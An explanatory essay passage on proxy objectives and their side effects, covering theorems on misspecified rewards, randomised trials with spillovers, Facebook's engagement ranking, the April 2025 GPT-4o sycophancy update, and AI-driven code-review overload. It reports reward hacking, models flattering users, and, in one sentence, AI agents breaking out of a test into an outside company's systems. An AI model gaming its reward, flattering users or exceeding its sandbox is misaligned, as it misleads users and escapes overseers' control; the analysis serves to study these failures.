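The divergence is zero if *p* and *q* are equal and grows as they move apart. If the event's true probability is *p*, the divergence can be read as the average evidence per trial, in bits, for *p* over *q*.

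The last ingredient is attainability. For each outcome, this is the chance that a fully informed agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over all the environments the agent might turn out to be in. Theorem 1 states that if the agent's expected performance is at least as good as the safety threshold *T*, then

mutual information ≥ (1/*a*) × D(*T* ‖ *q*)

where *a* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and *q* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward that goes with it. If the designer provides less information than this, performance falls below the threshold.

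The KL factor, D(*T* ‖ *q*), roughly reflects how much information it takes to identify one safe outcome. The attainability factor, 1/*a*, is there because the designer doesn't know, when writing the proxy, which outcomes the environment will allow, so the proxy needs a second choice in case the first is impossible, then a third, and so on. If each outcome has a one in 1,000 chance of being attainable, the agent will go through about 1,000 on average before it finds one it can achieve. If the safe outcomes run out first, the agent will do whatever happens to score highest among the rest.

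Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and *q* is 0.01. The KL factor is then

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

The table shows how the minimum changes with attainability.

| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Minimum information | Storage needed |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 4.7 bits | Less than a byte |
| One in 1,000 | 2,300 bits | About 300 bytes |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits | About 0.3 megabytes |
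| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | About 290 gigabytes |

A designer could easily supply 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than many photographs. 290 gigabytes is far more than people could write as instructions, but less than the text used to train a large language model. That text includes information about what people want, though only a small part of it would count towards the minimum.

The conclusion therefore depends on the attainability factor, which nobody has measured for a real system. Dividing attainability by 10,000 multiplies the whole bound by 10,000, while the same change to *q* raises the KL factor only from 2.33 to about 9 bits.

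Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the software agent. In their example, an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the plan might need millions or billions of them. But the KL factor depends on the information needed to find *a* safe outcome, which can be far less than the information needed to describe one fully. With a threshold of 0.5, the KL factor would reach a terabyte only if *q* were about 1 in 2^(16 trillion). Safe outcomes could conceivably be that rare, since almost every random terabyte of data is noise, but this would need a separate argument.

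### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the rewards of different outcomes to be independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about any other. An agent that had learned a six-hour blackout is bad would have no idea whether a seven-hour blackout is bad too. Human values are more regular than this, and developers train AI systems on examples of human judgement mainly because the systems can generalise from them.

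Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem for an extreme kind of generalisation. They divide outcomes into groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and different groups have independent rewards. The bound has the same form, but *a* is now the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that this kind of generalisation may not help much. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a group are always attainable together or not at all, the group is no more attainable than any one of its members.

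That assumption seems doubtful for the groups people care about. "The lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" covers an enormous number of exact histories. A capable agent could usually produce one of these histories, even though it could hardly ever produce a particular one chosen in advance. If the most attainable group has an attainability of one half, the bound is only 4.7 bits. With a bound that low, the theorem gives no reason to think a safe objective is hard to write, though it doesn't show that writing one is easy. It may still be hard because of borderline cases, where the agent has to decide whether a strange new outcome counts as nobody getting hurt.

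The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. But people know a lot about what is attainable, and engineers use that knowledge when they set goals. For example, the operators of an electricity grid know that it can run tomorrow much as it ran today, and that this would be acceptable. An objective based on the present state needs a much shorter contingency plan, but it may also rule out improvements.

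Finally, the agent knows its environment completely before it acts, including the probability of every outcome under every policy. The theorem therefore concerns values that the objective leaves out (route (a)), not failed prediction (route (b)). As AI systems learn more about the world, they should make fewer mistakes like Midgley's, which came from ignorance of the stratosphere. But they should also become better at exploiting whatever their objectives omit. In the model, an agent that doesn't understand the grid can't do much to it. The optimiser's curse is a better model of route (b), because it applies even to an agent that has the right objective but predicts imperfectly.

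### Why limited capability can help

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". Instead of letting the agent maximise the proxy without restraint, they have it choose a probability distribution *P* over policies that maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − D(*P* ‖ *P*₀)

Here *P*₀ spreads probability evenly over the best uninformed policies, and λ (lambda) is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent stays with *P*₀. As λ rises, it gives more weight to the proxy and less to staying close to *P*₀. The probability of each policy is proportional to its probability under *P*₀ multiplied by e^(λ × its expected proxy reward).

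By the theorem, however few bits the designer can provide, there is some proxy within that limit and some positive λ for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The theorem otherwise requires only that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others.

Stronger optimisation of a proxy can first raise true value and then sharply lower it. Suppose an agent chooses among a million policies. Half have a true value of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0. The other half have a true value of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1, except for one policy that exploits a flaw and has a true value of −1 and a proxy reward of 3. With no optimisation pressure (λ = 0), the average true value is 0.50. It rises to 0.59 at λ = 3, because the agent now mostly uses the better half. It falls to 0.21 at λ = 6 and to −0.91 at λ = 8, where the agent nearly always chooses the one bad policy.

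The theorem shows that a helpful level of pressure exists but not how to find it. In the example, a designer who measured only the proxy reward would see it rise all the way from λ = 0 to λ = 8. The guarantee is for a proxy made by weakening the true reward and adding random noise unrelated to it. A proxy that consistently rewards something harmful, such as engagement that comes from anger, might make things worse from the start. The improvement may also be tiny, since the proof covers only a very small amount of pressure.

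Developers already use similar restraints, often penalising a language model during training for moving too far from an earlier version (a KL penalty) or stopping the training early. Quantilisers, which choose at random among the better-looking options, use a related idea. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that a KL penalty does not always make optimisation useful. Suppose an agent behaves normally except once in a million conversations, when it triggers a fault that adds a billion points to its proxy reward. Its average proxy reward rises by 1,000, but the penalty is small because its behaviour has barely changed. In this result, the expected true value stays close to that of the original policy, so the optimisation achieves almost nothing. This failure is much milder than the one Marklund and colleagues describe.

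Experiments have found a similar rise and fall. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large model to stand in for human judgement, and trained other language models to score well on a proxy for it. As optimisation continued, the scores from the large model first rose and then fell. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress* cites experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, also from 2022, in which more capable agents got higher proxy rewards and lower true ones. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. Good results with weaker agents may therefore be a poor guide to how a stronger one will behave.

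In practice, today's large models rarely fail completely when they exploit a proxy, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). More often they learn to look good to their judges, for example by flattering users or writing longer answers. We would expect this at moderate optimisation pressure, but we would also expect it if the worst cases described by the theorems never occur.

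### Changing the objective along the way

In Theorem 1 the designer sets the objective once, before the agent has learned about its environment. Marklund and colleagues think an agent that keeps learning what people want could do better. People could correct it after seeing what it does, and it could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn people's wishes from its surroundings. The designer would then need to judge only the outcomes that come up, instead of preparing for every possible environment.

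Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out part of this idea in their earlier model by letting the person replace the proxy or switch off the robot at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot could destroy a huge amount of an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain in a named one, so the only completely safe choice is to switch it off immediately. It does help if the robot never wastes resources, meaning that it reduces an unnamed attribute only when this helps a named one. The person can then name the attributes that matter most at that moment relative to the resources needed to increase them, let the robot make a limited change, and choose again. Each round is guaranteed to improve the outcome until the most important attributes matter equally.

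If the robot can also hold every unnamed attribute constant, repeated corrections lead to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard when the list of unnamed attributes is long and unknown.

These guarantees hold only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can respond, and leaves people able to change its objective. They also require people to see the current state of everything they value. A content company could check the diversity of its recommendations every week and adjust the proxy. But before 1974 nobody suspected that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, so weekly corrections would have led to better refrigerators without protecting the ozone layer.

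It is also unclear how far the theorems apply to AI systems in use today. Developers usually release a system with fixed parameters after training, so it isn't explicitly maximising any reward when people use it. Marklund and colleagues note that such a system might still behave as if it were, and leave it to future work to establish when it would be safe.

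## Randomised trials of what changes at scale

A randomised trial measures what happened to a particular group of people, whereas a mathematical model shows what could happen under its assumptions. In an ordinary trial, researchers choose some people at random to receive a treatment and compare them with the rest. Companies test many app changes the same way, by giving a new feature to some users and not others.

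Comparing treated and untreated people works only if treating one person doesn't affect another, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. Suppose 100 people are competing for 50 jobs, and half of them receive coaching. If 30 of the coached people and 20 of the others find work, the trial shows a benefit of 20 percentage points (60% against 40%). But the coaching created no jobs, and without it about 25 people in each group would have found work. Coaching therefore raised the employment rate by 10 points in one group and lowered it by 10 in the other. An ordinary trial includes the harm to untreated people in its estimate of the benefit.

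### Randomising at two levels

Researchers can detect this harm if they also randomise how many people they treat in each place. In 2007 the French government began paying private agencies up to €2,100 for each young graduate they helped into a lasting job. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested the programme in two steps. First they randomly assigned each of 235 areas a share of eligible job seekers to offer help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). Then they picked that share at random within each area. The areas at 0% show what happens when nobody gets help, which an ordinary trial does not observe.

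In its simplest form, their analysis fits this equation:

chance of a long-term job = *a* + β × (offered help) + δ × (lives in an area where some people were offered help)

*a* is the chance in areas where nobody was offered help, and each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. β (beta) is the gap between people who were offered help and their neighbours who were not. An ordinary trial measures only β. δ (delta) is what the neighbours gained or lost because other people got help. The net effect on someone who was offered help is β + δ.

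After eight months, among people who had no job at the start, β was 2.5 percentage points and δ was −2.1. The net effect was about 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. It was low partly because only about a third of those offered help enrolled, and the rest faced tougher competition without receiving the help. After a year, even the gap between neighbours had disappeared.

Crépon and colleagues also estimate the effect for every 1,000 people who took part. In an ordinary trial, the programme would have appeared to create 57 extra long-term jobs, but the gain was only 36 when participants were compared with job seekers in areas where nobody got help. An estimated 48 of the roughly 2,300 untreated job seekers in the same areas as the participants missed out on long-term jobs they would otherwise have found. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the programme destroyed jobs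 on balance, but they provide no evidence that it created any.

The evidence of displacement has weaknesses. The neighbours' loss was significant only at the 10% level, meaning chance alone would produce a difference that large up to one time in ten. The loss should also have grown with the share of eligible graduates treated, but it didn't clearly do so. This may be because these graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so treating 75% of them instead of 25% raised the share of all young job seekers offered help by less than 10 percentage points. But as theory predicts, the losses were largest in the most competitive job markets, where they reached 7.7 points according to J-PAL, a research centre at MIT that promotes randomised trials. Crépon and colleagues had no data on ineligible workers, who may have lost jobs too.

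Displacement is not inevitable. Crépon and colleagues cite studies that found little sign of it in a British programme for young unemployed people and in an online job market.

### Results that shrink when programmes grow

Small trials can also exaggerate the benefits of a programme, even if nobody else is affected. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that leaves people's options and incentives much the same. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges reported in academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two units that run nudges for American governments. On average, the nudges in journals raised the share of people who did what the researchers wanted by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials.

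Most of this gap comes from how trials get into journals. According to the 2020 draft of *RCTs to Scale*, the typical treated group had 484 people in a published trial, enough to reliably detect effects of 6.3 points or more, and about 10,000 in a government trial, enough to detect 0.8 points. Researchers seldom write up trials that find nothing, so a small trial of a weak nudge gets published mainly when chance exaggerates its effect. This is another case of the optimiser's curse, with researchers and editors making the selection.

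The draft concluded that this selection could account for the whole gap, but the published version attributed about 70% of the gap to it. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. For example, academics more often contacted people in person, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) looks at other possible reasons for disappointing results, including substitution, where people do more of one thing and less of another. A trial that measured only the increase would overstate the benefit.

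The nudge results don't show that scale causes harm, and DellaVigna and Linos did not look for effects on the wider economy. But anyone who expects a benefit of 8.7 points when the real benefit is 1.4 will accept too many possible side effects in exchange.

A Kenyan trial offers better evidence that scale itself can change a result. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) studied contract teachers, whom schools hire for a fixed term at lower pay than civil servants. Of 192 schools, a third got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, a third through the government on the same terms, and a third got none. After 17 months, pupils in the World Vision group scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than pupils in schools with no contract teacher. The gain in the government group was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

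These figures are adjusted for earlier test scores because the groups happened to start at different levels. Without the adjustment, the gains were 0.15 and 0.12, so the difference between them depends heavily on the adjustment. Bold and colleagues think the adjustment is right and report that the result holds under several other checks.

There was little evidence that the charity had hired better teachers. The government paid its teachers later than the charity did, with an average delay of three months rather than two, and longer delays were associated with smaller gains in test scores. A political dispute may also have mattered. During the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The teachers' union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to give these teachers permanent jobs.

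That agreement did not cover teachers in the trial, but 38% of those in the government's schools believed the union represented their interests, compared with 15% in the charity's schools. Teachers who expected a permanent job had less reason to work hard for a renewed contract. In the government's schools, pupils gained about 0.3 standard deviations less if their teacher had been in contact with the union, while in the charity's schools such contact made no clear difference. The trial did not randomise contact with the union, so it may not have caused the gap. If it did, a small trial alone could not have revealed the problem, because the union was unlikely to call a national strike over 128 teachers.

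### When AI makes people's work more alike

Some side effects appear only when people's results are compared with each other. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which 293 people wrote very short stories. Some wrote alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Other people then rated the stories. Access to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by about 8%, and the writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test benefited most. But stories by people with access to one idea were about 11% more similar to each other than stories by people who wrote alone, and the increase was similar for those with access to five.

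A reader of any one story would probably notice only the improvement. As with the cover letters on Freelancer.com, the loss comes from everyone's combined use. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes similar findings elsewhere, including three studies in which a human-written essay added two to eight times as much variety of meaning to a collection as a GPT-4 essay.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by having AI write 300 plots in the roles of ten different characters. It concludes that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone ideas from the same model with the same instructions, and that designers can avoid it.

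Using a different company's model may help less. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and found that different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes with long identical passages. For example, when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the answers compared it to a river or a weaver. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found the same pattern across 23 models and 13 languages. How similar the answers were depended much more on how well a model handled a language than on features of the language itself.

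It is not yet clear why models are so alike. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) looks for the source in base models, which are models before developers train them to follow instructions. Some studies it reviews found that the later training reduces variety, but another found that models trained on people's preferences can do better than base models when variety and quality are judged together. It also notes that automatic measures capture differences in wording better than differences in meaning, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

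*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users. The experiments also leave out how readers respond. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's study had little reason to stand out. But a professional whose rivals all write similar stories might profit from writing a different one. That would reduce the loss of variety, though we don't know by how much.

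### What the 2020 feed experiments show

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics ran several large experiments with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Critics had argued that the company's ranking algorithms made Americans more hostile to their political opponents. For three months, Andrew Guess and colleagues assigned more than 40,000 users either the usual feed or one that showed posts in chronological order. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources but fewer uncivil ones. The change had no significant effect on political polarisation.

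In another of the experiments, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed some Facebook users about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources. They found no measurable change in attitudes and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Meta said the findings added to evidence that its platforms' main features do not, by themselves, cause harmful polarisation.

The experiments don't fully support that conclusion, because they changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users. If ranking by engagement rewards politicians and newspapers for being angrier, users with a chronological feed still see the angrier posts, and their friends still repeat them. In the terms of the French trial, the experiments measured β but not δ. The null results are good evidence that changing one adult's feed for three months does little to that person's attitudes, but they are little help in judging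 how a decade of ranking affected the country.

There is also a dispute over whether the feed used for comparison was typical. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, which they estimated cut the share of misinformation in what users saw by at least 24%. The normal algorithm might therefore have looked worse against a chronological feed than the temporary one did. The project's lead academics had already cautioned that the results might have been different at another time.

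A later experiment on X (formerly Twitter) suggests that a null result can also mislead when a study only removes an algorithm, because the algorithm's earlier effects may persist. In 2023 Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Turning the algorithm on moved people's views on some political issues in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back. One reason seems to be that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off significantly affected hostility between the parties, which fits the results from Facebook.

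Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured some of what trials of individuals leave out. They asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 to leave by themselves, but would have paid $28 for the other students at their university to leave with them. Researchers who removed one student at a time would conclude that students value TikTok, although on average these students would have preferred that nobody around them used it.

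### Chatbots and loneliness

In 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI tested whether chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent. They had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to a text version or one of two voice versions, and to personal, impersonal or unrestricted conversations. The differences between these groups were mostly small. By the end, the people who used the chatbot most were lonelier, depended on it more emotionally and socialised less.

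But the researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, and people who are already lonely may choose to use it more. All the participants had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran larger trials, also published in 2025, with 3,532 people in total. They altered a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Over a month, people found the relationship-seeking versions less enjoyable but became more attached to them and more interested in AI companionship. A company that measured only how often people came back would have recorded a success, even though a month of use had no detectable benefit for people's psychological and social health.

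These trials measured only the users, not the people around them. If someone talks to a chatbot instead of a friend, the friend may become lonelier too. Researchers could test this with the French design by offering a chatbot to different shares of students in many schools and measuring loneliness among those who weren't offered it.

### What trials cannot reach

Two-level trials need many separate areas, which makes it hard to measure effects on whole societies. People in the same area tend to have similar results, so each additional person from the same place provides less new information. If *n* people live in areas of *m* people each, and the correlation between people in the same area is ρ (rho), they provide roughly as much information as

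*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent people. Suppose researchers give a chatbot to one country and withhold it from another, and survey half a million people in each. Even if ρ is only 0.01, the million answers are worth about as much as 200 independent ones. Nor could anyone separate the chatbot's effect from everything else that differed between the two countries. If an effect works through national politics or a worldwide market, there may be no unaffected areas to compare with at all.

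Randomised trials can also miss effects that take years to appear. The chatbot trials lasted about a month and the feed experiments about three months, while lead and resistant bacteria did much of their harm over decades. Researchers could follow people for longer, but they would have to keep the comparison group away from the product throughout. Few people would give up a popular chatbot for ten years, and those who agreed would probably not be typical users.

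Even a well-run trial can miss rare harms. If none of 981 participants suffers a particular harm, the true rate could be as high as about one in 330 at the usual 95% level of confidence (3 ÷ 981). Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, that rate would mean more than 3.6 million people harmed. Ruling out a harm to one user in 100,000 would take about 300,000 participants.

Larger samples don't help detect a harm that nobody thought to measure. If researchers in 1930 had given CFC refrigerators to some households and ammonia ones to others, they would probably have counted poisonings and fires, and correctly concluded that CFCs were safer in the home. Damage to the ozone layer would have affected both groups equally, so comparing them could not have revealed it, however long the trial lasted.

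## AI products in use: effects seen after release

After a company releases a product to everyone, researchers no longer have the untreated group that makes a trial convincing. But they can see how millions of users, and the publishers, politicians and employers around them, respond over months or years. Most knowledge of the side effects of AI products in use comes from company records, developers' logs and published papers.

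### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed, the personalised list of posts each user sees, would encourage people to interact more with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that this was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, report that the change was also motivated by a fall in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, which made staff fear that people would eventually leave.

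Facebook's new formula measured how much "meaningful" interaction a post produced. Its internal point system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction, and 30 for a significant comment, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. As reported, an angry comment earned as many points as a friendly one. Before multipliers, a post that drew significant comments from 20 people arguing would earn 600 points, compared with 500 for a post that 500 people liked.

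The change partly worked. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had expected. The decline in comments slowed, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful. But when Facebook surveyed users in summer 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. Political parties in several countries told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to raise the share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

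The 2020 feed experiments could not measure this kind of effect. The documents are good evidence that some publishers and parties responded to the ranking, but they don't reliably show how much angrier posts on Facebook became. The Polish figure is one team's estimate. Peretti had his own reasons to object, since BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish pages about politics and society, but that rise followed the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which probably caused some of it.

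Facebook's spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation in general, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that the ranking rewarded angry posts.

In spring 2020 Facebook reduced the boost it gave civic and health posts for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other posts. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if it materially lowered the interaction score. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests of a similar change for political posts.

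The case began as an omission, route (a), because the score left out tone and accuracy. Facebook also failed to predict how publishers would respond, which is route (b). By 2020 neither description fit well, because the company knew about the problem and had fixed only part of it. The case then partly resembled the second version of Korinek and Balwit's story, in which Mark learns that his system increases polarisation and carries on.

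### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company intended the update to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to please users "sycophancy".

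OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. OpenAI trains the model on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

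A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the main signal and 3 points higher on user feedback. If feedback has a share *w* of the total weight, flattery's overall advantage is

3*w* − 2(1 − *w*) = 5*w* − 2

Training therefore favours flattery once *w* is above 40%. If *w* starts at 20% and two changes each add 15 percentage points, flattery overtakes frank answers only when both are made, so testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem.

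Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI trusted the users' approval over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

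By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company promised to test future models for sycophancy before release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user numbers look good, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before release.

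Like Ted's résumé filter, the episode fits two routes. OpenAI wanted its model to be frank but failed to foresee the flattery (b), and the reward used in training gave frankness too little weight (a). Omission can also harm people who never use the product. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test broke into an outside company's systems in pursuit of a narrow goal.

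OpenAI could correct the flattery within days because it still had the old version and gave up little by restoring it. Facebook's researchers understood their problem for much longer, but fixing it risked hurting a metric the company cared about.

### What users approve of

If people give a thumbs-up to answers that are bad for them, the trouble with GPT-4o was more than a mistake in one update. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tested this on conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the company Anthropic, where several of them worked. They used an automated tool to look through 1.5 million conversations for three risks:

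- the user could come to believe something false;
- the user could hand moral judgements over to the chatbot;
- the user could let the chatbot make decisions or take actions that ought to reflect the user's own values.

The most common kind of severe case, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were much higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In some of these, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send the chatbot's words unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

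Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a conversation seldom shows what the user values or does next. They found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. OpenAI had added this kind of signal to GPT-4o's training. A company that trains on such ratings needs something to counteract them, and the usual safeguards may be too weak. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind that Anthropic-style training uses to score answers. It had been explicitly trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the riskier answer a higher score. They acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer to a chatbot.

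Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. But the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed over that period.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of a million conversations were requests for advice on what to do next. An automatic classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is roughly one in 185 of all conversations, not counting sycophancy outside personal advice. It is unknown whether the people who received sycophantic advice went on to make worse decisions.

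Classifiers also make mistakes, and these matter more when the effect is rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches all of those but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. About half the conversations it flags will be harmless.

### Where the extra code went

Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the product. AI tools have made writing these changes much faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

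He and colleagues had records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, but this is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

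The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The side effect was that each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, because the total number rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
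|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved most of the additional ones without comment. The company's measure of success did not capture this. The company responded mainly by automating more, and late in the study it began letting software approve some changes.

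The code did not clearly get worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss defects that take longer to surface. Reviewing also teaches programmers how their colleagues' code works, and nobody measured how much of this knowledge the company lost. The company had many new projects and no limit on its AI budget, so its gains were probably larger than most firms can expect.

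The burden also seems to fall on people outside any one company. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers, and 77.8% said that the number of pull requests needing review had grown since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Low-effort submissions from newcomers were a particular problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that reviewers wrote fewer comments per line on all kinds of code, including code with no sign of AI use. If this is because reviewers are overloaded, programmers who never used AI tools now get less help with their work, an externality much like the one affecting workers who wrote their own cover letters.

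Later stages other than review also limit the benefit. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. It matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of AI tools raised the number of saved changes by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%.

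Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For a single stage that depends equally on AI output *A* and human effort *H*, both starting at 1, this means

finished work = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* rises by 180% and *H* stays the same, finished work rises by only 24%. Even if *A* rises without limit, finished work rises by only 26%. To exceed that, better tools would have to take over some of the human work, not just supply more code.

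Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. An app that nobody opens does little harm, but it takes up reviewers' time without benefiting anyone.

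The burden on reviewers is an example of route (c), accumulation. Each pull request may be worth having, but the harm comes from the number waiting for review, and each author sees only their own.

### Scientists on the same ground

In science, no single maker chooses the goal. Scientists want discoveries, but their careers depend on publications and citations. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied how AI affects both discovery and careers, using 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and checked its accuracy against experts' judgements.

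Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Productive people may be more likely to take up AI, but the advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. They do not claim to have fully established the cause.

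One study measured the variety of scientific papers by converting each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together, and calculating how much of the space a sample of papers covered. Papers that used AI covered 4.63% less space than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted paper also cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same paper written without AI, which suggests that scientists were working on the same problems without building on each other's results. The main reason for the narrowing seems to be that AI works best where data are plentiful, and there is little data on some basic questions, such as how natural phenomena began.

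Hao and colleagues found that AI papers are less varied than other papers, and they conclude that AI shrinks the range of topics that science studies. That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because adding a cluster of similar papers to the existing ones doesn't make science as a whole any narrower. Science narrows only if scientists leave neglected topics to join the cluster, which is plausible given the career rewards, but the comparison didn't measure it. AI papers were also only 0.75% of the total, though their share is growing quickly.

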